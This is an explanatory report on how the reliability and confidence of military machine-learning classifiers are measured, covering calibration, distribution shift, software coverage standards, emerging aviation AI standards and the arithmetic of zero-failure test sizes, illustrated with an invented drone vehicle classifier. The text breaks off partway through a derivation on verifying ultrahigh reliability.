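# Measuring the Reliability and Confidence of Machine-Learning Systems in Military Use

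## What do reliability and confidence mean for a military system that learns from data?

Armed forces use machine learning to pick out vehicles in video, to steer robots and, more recently, to draft text. A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Before a commander relies on one, somebody has to estimate how often it will be right, under which conditions, and how much weight a soldier should give to any single output. Engineers spoke of the reliability of engines and radios long before militaries used machine learning, and "confidence" came from statistics and ordinary speech. Both words need care, especially "confidence", because people in the field use it in at least four senses and often don't say which they mean.

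### From image to label

This section and later ones use the example of an imagined system that labels each vehicle in drone video as an armoured vehicle, a truck or a civilian car. It works by day, at dusk and through smoke. The example is not based on a real system, and all its figures are invented.

The model inside it is a neural network, which the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes as layers of interconnected nodes. A video frame reaches the computer as a grid of numbers for the brightness of each pixel. Each node in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). The next layer does the same with the results. The last layer has one node per label and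 yields one raw number for each, say 4.0 for armoured vehicle, 1.5 for truck and 0.5 for car. A final formula, called softmax, turns these raw numbers *z* into positive scores that add up to one:

score of label *i* = exp(*zᵢ*) / (sum of exp(*zⱼ*) over all labels *j*)

Here the scores are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the system reports "armoured vehicle" with a score of 0.90. The three scores add up to one whatever the picture shows, so one of them may be high even for a photograph of a cow.

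The computer sets the weights using images that developers collect and people label. The weights start as random numbers. For each image, the computer compares the scores with the true label and calculates a penalty, commonly minus the natural logarithm of the true label's score. If the vehicle above really is armoured, the penalty is about 0.1; if it is a truck, the penalty is over 2.5. The computer uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to lower the penalty, moves every weight slightly that way, and repeats this over many images until the penalty stops falling. Vision models can have hundreds of millions of weights, and an engineer generally cannot tell what any one of them means.

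A network of that size can come close to memorising its training images, so its success on them proves little. Developers therefore set aside some labelled data, typically 10 to 30 per cent according to the guidebook, as a held-out test set that they don't use in training. They may reserve more for outside testers. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, compares testing on the training data to giving a student the answers along with the exam paper, and testing on unrelated data to examining a student of French on the history of art.

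Suppose the imagined classifier does this on its test set:

| Condition | Test images | Correct | Accuracy | Average score of the reported label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 873 | 97% | 0.97 |
| Dusk | 80 | 68 | 85% | 0.94 |
| Smoke | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0.92 |
| All | 1,000 | 952 | 95.2% | 0.97 |

### Reliability per use and per hour

Reliability is the probability that a system does its required task without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. For equipment that runs continuously, engineers usually state it over time. If a pump fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, its chance of running *t* hours without failure is exp(−λ*t*). At an average of one failure per 500 hours, the pump has a 98% chance of lasting ten hours. For something that works on demand, such as an ejection seat, reliability is more naturally stated per use.

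A classifier fits the second description better, with each vehicle counting as one use. If it labels each vehicle correctly with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the probability that it labels *n* vehicles without a mistake is *pⁿ*. At 95.2% per vehicle and 20 vehicles an hour, the chance of an hour without a mistake is only 0.952²⁰, or about 37%.

It is optimistic to assume that errors are independent, though. A drone circling a truck in smoke may misidentify it in frame after frame, so errors cluster in some hours and are absent from others. The Department of Defense tells its testers that mean time between failures is not an adequate measure for such systems. Software does not wear out, and a learned model's errors are unpredictable in both timing and size, so testers will have to define new measures.

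The 95.2% in the table is a reliability per use only if the vehicles in the field resemble the test set, nine-tenths of which came from daylight. Suppose a unit meets 40% of its vehicles by day, 40% at dusk and 20% through smoke. The same model's expected accuracy is then 0.4 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.55, or about 84%. Even this estimate relies on a smoke figure drawn from 20 images. Dstl notes that a count of correct answers on a test set gives confidence in performance on that data, but may give little insight into failures on other data.

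Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Mistaking a civilian car for an armoured vehicle could get its occupants killed, while mistaking a truck for a car may only lose some information. The guidebook's example is a terrorism predictor that is almost perfectly accurate but useless, because it always answers "no attack". Testers therefore also report precision, the share of "armoured vehicle" labels that are right, and recall, the share of real armoured vehicles that the system finds.

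How reliable a system must be depends on its task. *Measuring Reliability*, a discussion card for British defence project teams produced in collaboration with Dstl, ties the threshold to the setting and the consequences of failure. It also requires a system that replaces people or an established method to be at least as reliable as they were. That minimum seems sensible, but it means measuring the people too, ideally on the same footage.

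### Four meanings of confidence

The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) is a rapporteur's summary of a three-day workshop that the US Army sponsored in September 2022 on how it could come to rely on AI in command and control. Jennie Hwang, who co-chaired the planning committee, said that confidence sounds like an intangible feeling, but that justified confidence in AI requires software, hardware, data, computing, communication and human integration to work together, as well as an honest assessment of uncertainty. This definition is broad, and the narrower ones below are easier to check.

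A statistical *confidence level* describes the procedure used to calculate a bound, not the chance that the system's next label is right. From 873 correct answers on 900 daylight images, a standard calculation gives a lower bound of about 96% on the true daylight accuracy, at a confidence level of 95%. If testers repeatedly drew fresh sets of 900 daylight images and calculated a bound from each, at least 95% of those bounds would be at or below the true accuracy.

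A *confidence score* is the number attached to one output, such as the 0.90 above. Scores are well calibrated when they match how often the answers are correct. In smoke, the imagined classifier is badly calibrated, with an average score of 0.92 and an accuracy of 55%. At the workshop, Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania described another way to express doubt about an output, the prediction set, which is a list of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For a blurred picture of a small animal, the set might be "squirrel, weasel or muskrat". But Roth warned that the usual guarantee is an average over all cases, so the sets could miss the true label every time for a group that makes up less than 5% of cases. Images with smoke make up 2% of the imagined test set, so a 95% guarantee could hold overall while failing on every one of them.

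An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. People speak of the confidence such a case gives them. The strength of the case depends on how well the evidence supports the claim. Dstl wants the evidence to include the results of deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, and suspects that anyone who finds no unfavourable evidence has not looked hard enough.

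The *operator's trust* is a state of mind, though it shows in behaviour. The Department of Defense considers trust well placed when an operator's reliance on a system matches the system's performance. Operators can rely on a system too much or too little. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates invite too much deference, while troops bypass systems they do not trust. More trust is not always the aim. Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology told the workshop about a study in which people learned more about the picture of the world behind an automated suggestion. They performed better on the task, trusted the AI less, and got better at telling when it was wrong.

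The imagined classifier can be reliable in some of these senses and unreliable in others at the same time. Its daylight bound is sound, but its scores in smoke are worthless. An assurance case that permits use only in clear daylight could still be strong, because it does not cover use in smoke. An operator who has watched weeks of correct daylight labels may well believe "armoured vehicle, 0.96" over a smoke-covered road, or may react to one embarrassing error by switching the system off at noon, when it works best.

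### Inputs that the training data did not cover

Smoke and dusk both change the distribution of a model's inputs, meaning which inputs occur and how often. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of the data a model was trained or tested on and that of the data it receives in use. A unit that moves from midday to evening patrols causes a shift even if every image resembles something in the training set, because the proportions of midday and evening images change. An *out-of-distribution input* is an input of a kind not represented in the training data, such as an image of a vehicle under a camouflage net, or a frame from a thermal camera when all the training images came from an ordinary one. The softmax formula still gives such an input a label.

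Dstl deliberately leaves the definition of a "match" with the training data loose, and acknowledges that it is not always easy to decide whether an input is close enough for safe use. Among the inputs a system may receive in operation, it distinguishes those from a faulty part, such as a broken camera, and those prepared by an attacker. The Department of Defense says that a dirty lens may be enough to spoil a model's performance.

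Many statistical guarantees hold only if new data come from the same distribution as the old. At the Army workshop, Ankur Taly of Google named unrepresentative test sets as a shortcoming of current evaluation. Roth said that the standard method for building prediction sets fails when the distribution shifts, and he presented an algorithm that tolerates unanticipated shifts.

### What is special to military use

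Hospitals and carmakers also face distribution shift, but military users have less data with which to notice it. Classification rules restrict who may handle and share footage, and a country at peace has few pictures of an opponent's newest vehicles in battle. Testers of complex systems also use a technology's history to decide what they can leave untested, and AI has very little of that history. Radar, by contrast, has had some 80 years of gradual changes, tests and operator experience, as Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, pointed out to the workshop. Developers can fill gaps in the data with synthetic images, but a model trained on those will do well in the field only if they share the patterns that matter in real images. Developers and operators usually don't know beforehand which patterns those are.

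Catherine Crawford of IBM reminded the workshop that a deployed military system will also face an adversary who has AI. An attacker can make a model err by changing an input too slightly for a person to notice, or plant a hidden fault for later use by changing a small amount of training data. This is a bigger problem for reliability statistics than smoke or bad weather, which don't target the classifier's weaknesses, because an opponent who learns of a weakness has every reason to exploit it.

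Some serious errors involve cases that rarely appear in a random sample. If one vehicle in 10,000 is an ambulance, a random sample of 1,000 vehicles has about a 90% chance of containing none. The test then can't measure how often the system misidentifies ambulances, which is the mistake that matters most. The Department of Defense warns that, for systems that must work in very rare events, representative data will not be enough and may even be counterproductive. Testers have to add ambulances on purpose and then weight the results, because raw accuracy on the altered test set no longer estimates accuracy in the field.

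Suppliers can make reliability and confidence harder to measure. A contractor may regard the training data, the synthetic images or the details of the model as intellectual property, and the contract determines what the government may see. In some systems, testers cannot query the model on its own and have to infer its weaknesses from the behaviour of the whole vehicle or weapon.

### Who does the measuring

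Research laboratories, including the US Army Research Laboratory and Dstl, develop and try out methods. Developmental testers work alongside a programme while its design can still change, and the 2025 guidebook is for them. Operational testers examine a system under realistic mission conditions. The guidebook recommends introducing some of that realism much earlier, because a model is likely to behave significantly differently in operational use than in a laboratory test.

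The Pentagon also has an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational tests across the services. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense directed the office to drop functions not required by statute and to reduce its staff, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by GAO, the audit arm of Congress. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order cut 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and that the number had recovered to 45 by September 2025. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later, although some left the list because their testing was complete or the programme had ended. The office also lost two directorates, one of which had handled emerging technologies.

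The Pentagon is looking for ways to test more AI faster. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, wanted a common test "harness" for any contractor's model. The harness would include simulated attacks and degraded networks, and would compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together.

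## Why does ordinary software assurance not carry over to neural networks?

Engineers have decades of practice in showing that the software in aircraft and weapons is fit for use, usually without assigning the code a probability of failure. They argue from how people specified, wrote and checked it. That works for a program whose logic a person wrote, but a neural network's behaviour depends on weights set by training.

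### How engineers assure hand-written software

One of the best-documented versions of ordinary software assurance is DO-178C, a civil aviation standard that many military aircraft programmes also use. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, asking what would happen if a function failed. They then give the function a level from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The more severe the possible failure, the more evidence they must produce.

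They then write requirements, which are testable statements such as "the system shall withhold a label when the camera reports a fault". They break each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code directly from them. *Requirements tracing* links every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Following these links forwards reveals requirements that nobody has implemented or tested, and following them backwards reveals code that no requirement calls for.

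Reviewers read the requirements, the design and the code. Static analysis tools examine the code without running it and flag possible errors such as division by zero. Testers then check each requirement. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that these tests include equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

*Structural coverage* is the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that these tests have exercised. It is mainly a check on the tests and the requirements. If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. DO-178C requires coverage of every statement at level C and every branch outcome at level B. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage*, a stricter measure that requires tests to show that each condition in a branch can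 change the branch's outcome on its own.

### A branch with two conditions

Suppose the software around the imagined vehicle classifier shows a label only if its score is at least 0.80 *and* the camera is healthy. There are four possible cases:

| Test | Score at least 0.80? | Camera healthy? | Correct result | Result if the programmer typed "or" instead of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Show | Show |
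| 2 | No | Yes | Withhold | Show |
| 3 | Yes | No | Withhold | Show |
| 4 | No | No | Withhold | Withhold |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the score, and the correct result changes, so the score alone can change the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the camera. Tests 1, 2 and 3 therefore achieve full modified condition/decision coverage, and test 4 is unnecessary. With *n* independent conditions, this coverage takes at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2*ⁿ*. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

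The last column shows what the stricter requirement adds. Tests 1 and 4 together exercise both outcomes of the branch, which would satisfy level B, but they give the same results whether the programmer typed "and" or "or". Tests 2 and 3 reveal whether the operator is wrong.

### The same measure on a network

The program that runs a neural network repeats the same few steps for every node. Its main branch replaces a negative sum with zero. That branch has a single condition, so full coverage needs one negative sum and one positive sum. An image passing through thousands of nodes will almost certainly produce both, so one photograph of a cow can bring the code of a military vehicle classifier to 100% coverage.

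If an engineer replaces the trained weights with their random starting values, the coverage stays at 100%, although the labels are now guesses. Because coverage is the same before and after training, it gives almost no information about what the network has learned, though it can still help reveal a mistake in the arithmetic.

Treating each node as a branch, since it is either active or set to zero, produces too many combinations to test. A network of only 1,000 such nodes has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive nodes, a number with 302 digits. The shortcut of *n* + 1 tests does not help, because no requirement specifies what any single node should do, so a tester has nothing to compare its value with.

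### The assumptions that fail

The problem with coverage is part of a wider one. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from a French-led group that included Airbus, Thales and the French defence procurement agency, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) trace much of this wider problem to the fact that data, rather than instructions, determine how a learned component behaves. Several assumptions behind ordinary assurance depend on the instructions that determine how a conventional program behaves.

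Engineers who assure ordinary software assume that they can write a *complete specification*. Nobody can write a rule that defines a truck in terms of pixels, and a team that could would have little need for machine learning. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives seeing in poor visibility as an example of a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. A customer can still state a requirement for the whole function, such as "label 95% of trucks correctly at dusk", but it is difficult to break that down into requirements for the parts. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, also identifies this as a difference from conventional systems. Instead, the training images serve as part of the specification. If they include no trucks under camouflage nets, the specification omits that case, even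 though nobody decided to leave it out.

The training goal can also be wrong. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical weapons detector whose developers are rewarded for catching every attack. Training then penalises missed attacks heavily, which tends to increase false alarms, possibly until troops cannot use the device, even though the developers have met their specification.

Engineers can review and trace ordinary software because its logic is readable. A reviewer who sees "or" where the requirement has "and" can point to the error, but millions of weights give the reviewer nothing to compare with the requirement. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), slides on a draft standard from two bodies that write rules for aviation equipment, the machine develops the low-level design, and engineers cannot trace that design directly to functional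 needs. They can still trace the code to the weights, since a trained network defines exactly what the computer should calculate, but they cannot say which weights implement "recognise a truck at dusk". They also cannot search for behaviour that nobody asked for. If a classifier has learned to recognise trucks partly by the roads they stand on, no separate line of code produces that behaviour.

Testers also rely on *similar inputs producing similar outputs*, which lets one test stand for many. Ordinary software does not always do this. In the example above, the software hides the label at a score of 0.799 and shows it at 0.801. But an engineer can read the threshold in the code and test on both sides of it.

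Neural networks are harder to test because random sampling can miss small changes to an input that cause errors, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a network's raw score for "armoured vehicle" is 2.5 higher than its score for "truck" on an image of 10,000 pixels. Changing any one pixel by 1% of the brightness range moves this lead up or down by 0.0003. If all the pixels change and every change pushes the lead down, it falls by 10,000 × 0.0003, or 3.0, and the label flips to "truck". A person might not notice any difference in the image. If the changes are random instead, they mostly cancel, and the lead typically moves by about √10,000 × 0.0003, or 0.03. A tester who adds random noise to the image would therefore be very unlikely to see the failure. Real networks follow this linear arithmetic only approximately, and only near a given image.

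This sensitivity differs from randomness, though the two are easy to confuse. Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic, and chance does play a part in training. Once the weights are fixed, though, most classifiers give the same label every time they receive exactly the same numbers. But a drone never records exactly the same numbers twice, and the Department of Defense warns that testers may therefore be unable to reproduce a failure.

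Ordinary assurance also depends on engineers being able to find a fault and fix it locally. A programmer who typed "or" instead of "and" can fix the mistake by changing one word. When a classifier mistakes a smoke-covered truck for an armoured vehicle, the cause may be spread across many weights or be a shortage of smoky images in the training data. Techniques that estimate which parts of an image influenced a label sometimes help with the diagnosis. The usual repair is to add images and retrain the network.

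Retraining a neural network breaks the assumption that changes have local effects. In well-structured code, engineers can trace which functions a change can reach and concentrate their repeat tests there. Training adjusts weights that the network also uses for other images. Suppose a new version of the imagined classifier gets 876 of the 900 daylight images right, up from 873. It could have corrected three errors and made no new ones, or it could have corrected 15 and introduced 12, some of them on vehicles that soldiers had learned to expect it to recognise. Total accuracy would be the same either way, so testers have to compare the versions image by image.

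None of these assumptions holds perfectly for hand-written software either. Large programs have gaps in their specifications, and a small change in one module can break another. But engineers can narrow the search for faults by reading the code, which they mostly can't do with a neural network.

### What the Pentagon tells its testers

The Pentagon's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing covers many of the same problems from the tester's side. It describes itself as the testing community's current consensus, with revisions expected. Later releases are planned to include more on generative AI and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

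The Department of Defense mainly distinguishes machine learning from what it calls procedural AI, in which people write the rules, as in expert systems and conventional grammar checkers. For a tester, procedural AI is "just software". Standard methods apply, and relating a component's behaviour to that of the whole system poses no special difficulty. A classifier that counted wheels and measured length by written rules might be much less accurate than a neural network, but it would be easier to assure because a reviewer could read the rules and a tester could test each branch.

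The guidebook lists five recurring problems with machine learning: outputs that are unpredictable in practice, sensitivity to small changes in input, models too complex or opaque to understand, very large numbers of parameters, and a complicated dependence on training data. Rapid changes to the systems make all of these problems worse.

The Department of Defense concludes from this that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. For a system with a large number of possible states, "comprehensive" means that testers must be able to describe the limits within which it will work, estimate its behaviour between the points they test, and extend the results beyond them. They lack a theory that would justify those steps for a learned model. This standard is weaker than testing every input, which nobody could do even for ordinary software. A function that takes two 32-bit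 numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer running a million tests a second would need over 580,000 years to try them all.

Testers know from physics that an aircraft's behaviour changes sharply near the speed of sound, and from research on people that conversation over a radio link suffers as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. They can therefore test closely around those points and space their tests more widely elsewhere. For most machine-learning models, nobody can predict where the equivalent points lie, and poor performance may appear intermittently across the whole range of conditions.

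That undermines *design of experiments*, the statistical practice of testing a few informative conditions and estimating the rest. Suppose the imagined classifier is 95% accurate at 500 metres and 85% at 1,500 metres. A tester would expect about 90% at 1,000 metres, but accuracy could be much lower there if the training images contained few vehicles of that apparent size. The Department of Defense warns that these methods tend to make a learned system look more predictable than it is. It suggests using them to estimate average performance and searching separately for the worst cases, using the result of each test to choose the next.

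This advice is sound but limited. Unlike structural coverage, a search for serious failures has no natural stopping point, and finding none may mean that testers looked in the wrong place.

### Neuron coverage

Software researchers tried to restore a way to decide when to stop testing by adapting structural coverage to neural networks. *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's nodes, or neurons, whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If one image activates neurons 1 and 2 in a four-neuron network and another activates neurons 2 and 3, the two images together give 75% coverage. Pei and colleagues found that ten randomly chosen inputs could run all of a network's code while leaving most of its neurons inactive, so neuron coverage could at least distinguish small test sets from larger ones.

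They also built a tool that alters images to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. These disagreements help with the missing specification because they point to likely errors without anyone having to define the correct output first. For example, if two networks steer a car left and a third steers it right on the same road, at least one is probably wrong. The tool found thousands of such errors.

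Activating each neuron once is a weak requirement, so other researchers proposed stricter measures. *DeepGauge* (Ma et al., 2018) divides the range of values that each neuron produced during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun et al., 2018) adapts modified condition/decision coverage. In one version, the tests must show that one neuron can switch another in the next layer on or off while the rest of the first neuron's layer stays the same.

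It was still unclear whether higher coverage finds more faults. Li and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that earlier tools had probably found errors because they searched for harmful alterations, and that the coverage they achieved had little to do with their success. In a preliminary study, they found deliberately altered images throughout the finely divided space that coverage measures define, while natural images were sparse in it.

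Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested the link between neuron coverage and test quality more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified existing methods for generating misleading images to also reward the activation of more neurons. Higher coverage went with fewer detected defects, less natural images and a stronger bias towards particular labels, which suggests that coverage is not a good guide to test quality.

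These experiments are evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests. They provide less evidence about its use as a rough warning, for example when a large group of neurons that were active on the training images stays inactive on a set of field images. The experiments also used altered images as defects, and the faults that affect a drone in smoke may behave differently.

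Code coverage has critics too. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, compared 31,000 sets of tests for five Java programs. After controlling for the number of tests in each set, they found only a weak to moderate correlation between coverage and the number of planted faults the tests caught. Still, an engineer can investigate an untested line of code by asking what it was written to do, which is usually not possible for an inactive neuron.

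### What still carries over

Besides its network, a fielded classifier includes hand-written software that decodes the video, resizes each frame, applies the score threshold and draws the label on a screen. Ordinary requirements, reviews and test coverage work for all of this software. They can also catch mistakes that look like failures of learning. For example, if the code that prepares frames for the network swaps the red and blue channels, accuracy may drop, and a simple test with a known image will find the cause.

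Hazard analysis also transfers, because it starts from the consequences of a wrong output and does not depend on how the system produced it. Configuration control, the practice of recording which version of each component is in use, transfers too, but for a learned system the record has to include the training data and the weights as well as the code. Engineers can also use an ordinary software test, with a precise specification, to check that the network on a drone's small processor gives the same answers, within a stated tolerance, as the version that developers tested in the laboratory.

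Engineers can still trace requirements, but they trace them to data. For the requirement about trucks at dusk, an engineer can list the relevant training and test images, and if there are none, the data have a gap. The Department of Defense distinguishes between verifying data and validating them. Verification means checking whether the data are suitable for building and testing a model, for instance whether the labels are correct and whether anyone has tampered with them. Validation means checking whether the data suit the mission and cover it fully. The department recommends that developers supply a "data card" recording where the data came from, what they were collected for, how developers processed them and what their known limitations are.

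These methods can eliminate many causes of failure, and a programme that skips them because "AI is different" will probably miss easy fixes. But they do not show whether the network has learned the right thing. Evidence of that has to come mostly from measured performance, and partly from mathematical proofs about limited properties of the network.

### Where aviation standards stand in late 2026

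Aviation bodies are trying to combine the assurance methods that carry over to neural networks with new evidence about learning. SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019. Its first major document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analysed why engineers could not reliably use the existing standards for AI. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the document concluded that those standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry needed new ways to show compliance.

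The committee's proposed answer is a standard that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the August 2025 draft keeps the hazard analysis and the existing standards for ordinary software and hardware. It adds a unit called the "machine learning constituent", which groups one or more models with the data processing they need. Engineers set requirements for this unit as a whole, then follow a separate process for its data, training and verification. The draft bases safety in machine learning on performance thresholds and accepted error, which makes assurance more statistical than it is under DO-178C.

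The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and whose weights stay fixed in service. It excludes levels A and B, so engineers could not use it for a function whose failure might be catastrophic. It also leaves out information security and human factors. These limits are reasonable for a start, but they rule out some of the uses for which a military would most want assurance.

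The timetable has slipped. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting guidance and a study of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, is working on binding rules and technical guidance at the same time. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, and gave the public three months to comment. EASA wrote the proposal in response to the European Union's AI Act, to provide a framework that individual areas of aviation can adopt. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal was planned for 2026 to fit the framework to the rules for particular areas. Ryan's *EASA Prepares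 for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September 2026 that EASA was moving toward those more specific requirements.

The guidance consists of "concept papers". The second, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them under human oversight. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June 2026, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which a person may be remote or absent. The comment period ended on 12 August. EASA already applies the first two papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product, so applicants do not have to wait for the final rules. The guidance is for civil aviation, but military authorities, which certify their own aircraft, can adopt as much of it as they choose.

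## How many tests does it take to demonstrate a given reliability?

Engineers cannot judge a network's reliability by reading its weights, so most of the evidence has to come from running it on examples and counting its mistakes. How many examples they need depends on the reliability they want to show, the confidence level, and how many mistakes the network makes. With video, it also depends on how many separate scenes the examples come from.

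### A test with no failures

Suppose a customer requires the imagined classifier to label at least 90% of vehicles correctly. Testers show it *n* vehicles, chosen independently, and it labels all of them correctly. If its true reliability is *R*, the probability of that result is *Rⁿ*. A classifier that is only 89% reliable would get ten out of ten right about 31% of the time, so ten correct labels are weak evidence that a classifier meets the requirement.

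To reach a confidence level *C*, testers need enough trials that a classifier below the requirement would pass with a probability of at most 1 − *C*. The hardest one to catch sits just under the required *R*, which gives the condition

*Rⁿ* ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(*R*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure rule:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

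For 90% reliability at 90% confidence, this is −2.303 / −0.1054, or 21.9, so the test needs 22 trials. Showing 99% reliability at 95% confidence takes 299 trials, and showing 99.9% at the same confidence takes 2,995. At 95% confidence, the number of trials is close to three divided by the permitted failure rate, so each extra nine in the reliability requirement multiplies it by about ten. Raising the confidence level has a much smaller effect. For 99% reliability, going from 95% to 99% confidence increases the number of trials from 299 to 459.

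The rule applies to a fuse as well as to a neural network. It assumes that the trials are independent, that they are run under the conditions in which the system will operate, and that testers can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### What one failure costs

If a system fails once, testers can calculate an exact binomial bound by adding the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

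*Rⁿ* + *n*(1 − *R*)*Rⁿ*⁻¹ ≤ 1 − *C*

For a 99% requirement and 473 trials, the two terms are 0.009 and 0.041, which add up to just under 0.05. Each additional failure allowed adds another term to the sum.

| Requirement | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at 90% confidence | 22 | 38 | 52 |
| 99% at 95% confidence | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% at 95% confidence | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

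If testers run the planned 299 trials and see one failure, they can still claim 98.4% reliability at 95% confidence, but not 99%. By the same calculation, the imagined classifier's 11 correct labels out of 20 in smoke show only that its reliability there is at least about 35%.

The shortest test, which allows no mistakes, can also reject good systems. A classifier that is 99.9% reliable makes only a tenth of the permitted errors, but it has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 299 trials and failing. If the plan allows one mistake in 473 trials, the chance of failing falls to about 8%. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Suppliers have reason to calculate the producer's risk before agreeing to a short zero-failure test.

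Testers have to settle the plan beforehand. If they run 299 trials and extend the test to 473 after a single failure, a classifier that is exactly 99% reliable has two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing is 7.6% instead of 5%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that fixing one fault can introduce another, and that the only way to become confident in the fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without a failure. Retraining can change a network's answers on any image, so it is safest to restart the count of tests with new images. Reusing the old ones would mostly show that the developers had fixed the mistakes they already knew about.

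### Six thousand frames that count as 99

The zero-failure rule applies only to independent trials, and consecutive video frames are not independent, because a mistake in one frame tends to persist in the next.

Suppose testers have 6,000 labelled frames, made up of 20 clips of 300 frames each. The within-clip correlation, ρ, measures how far frames from the same clip tend to be right or wrong together. It is zero if they are no more alike than frames from different clips, and one if every frame in a clip has the same result. With *m* frames in each clip, the correlation increases the variance of the measured accuracy by a factor called the design effect:

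design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The 1 in the design effect is a frame's own contribution to the variance, and each of the other *m* − 1 frames in the clip adds ρ. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.2, or 60.8. Dividing the 6,000 frames by 60.8 gives an *effective sample size* of about 99, which means they carry about as much information about accuracy as 99 independent frames.

If the classifier labels 95% of the frames correctly, a tester who treats the frames as independent would calculate a lower bound on accuracy of about 94.5%, at 95% confidence. Accounting for the correlation lowers the bound to about 91.4%. With no errors, the two upper bounds on the error rate differ by a larger factor, because 6,000 independent successes would support a claim of 99.95% accuracy, while 99 support only 97%.

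Even the 97% is doubtful, because a test without errors gives no information about how errors cluster, so the tester has to get ρ from another source. A more cautious approach is to count each clip as one trial. If the classifier makes no mistakes on twenty clips, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it will classify a new clip without a mistake at least 86% of the time. This figure applies only to whole clips, but it doesn't depend on a guess about ρ.

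Longer clips would barely increase the effective sample size. With 20 clips and a correlation of 0.2, it can never exceed 20 / 0.2, or 100, however many frames each clip contains. Keeping only every tenth frame would cut the labelling by nine-tenths and still give an effective sample size of 88, assuming the correlation stays the same. Spreading the 6,000 frames over 600 clips of ten frames each would raise the effective sample size to about 2,140.

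Clips can be correlated too. Twenty clips of the same three trucks, filmed on one range on one afternoon, share the same lighting, background and camera. A test report that gives only the number of frames therefore omits how many different vehicles, places and days they came from, which is what a reader most needs to know.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

An ordinary test budget is enough to demonstrate 99% reliability, but safety-critical systems can have requirements millions of times stricter. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider this figure less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and the system is only one of many on board.

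Two NASA researchers worked out what it would take to verify a requirement of this kind: Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, another paper from 1993. Because the world supplies software with inputs at random, its errors also appear at random. If each input causes a failure with probability *p*, and *K* inputs arrive per hour, the probability of failure within *t* hours is

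1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴷᵗ*, or approximately 1 − exp(−*Kpt*)

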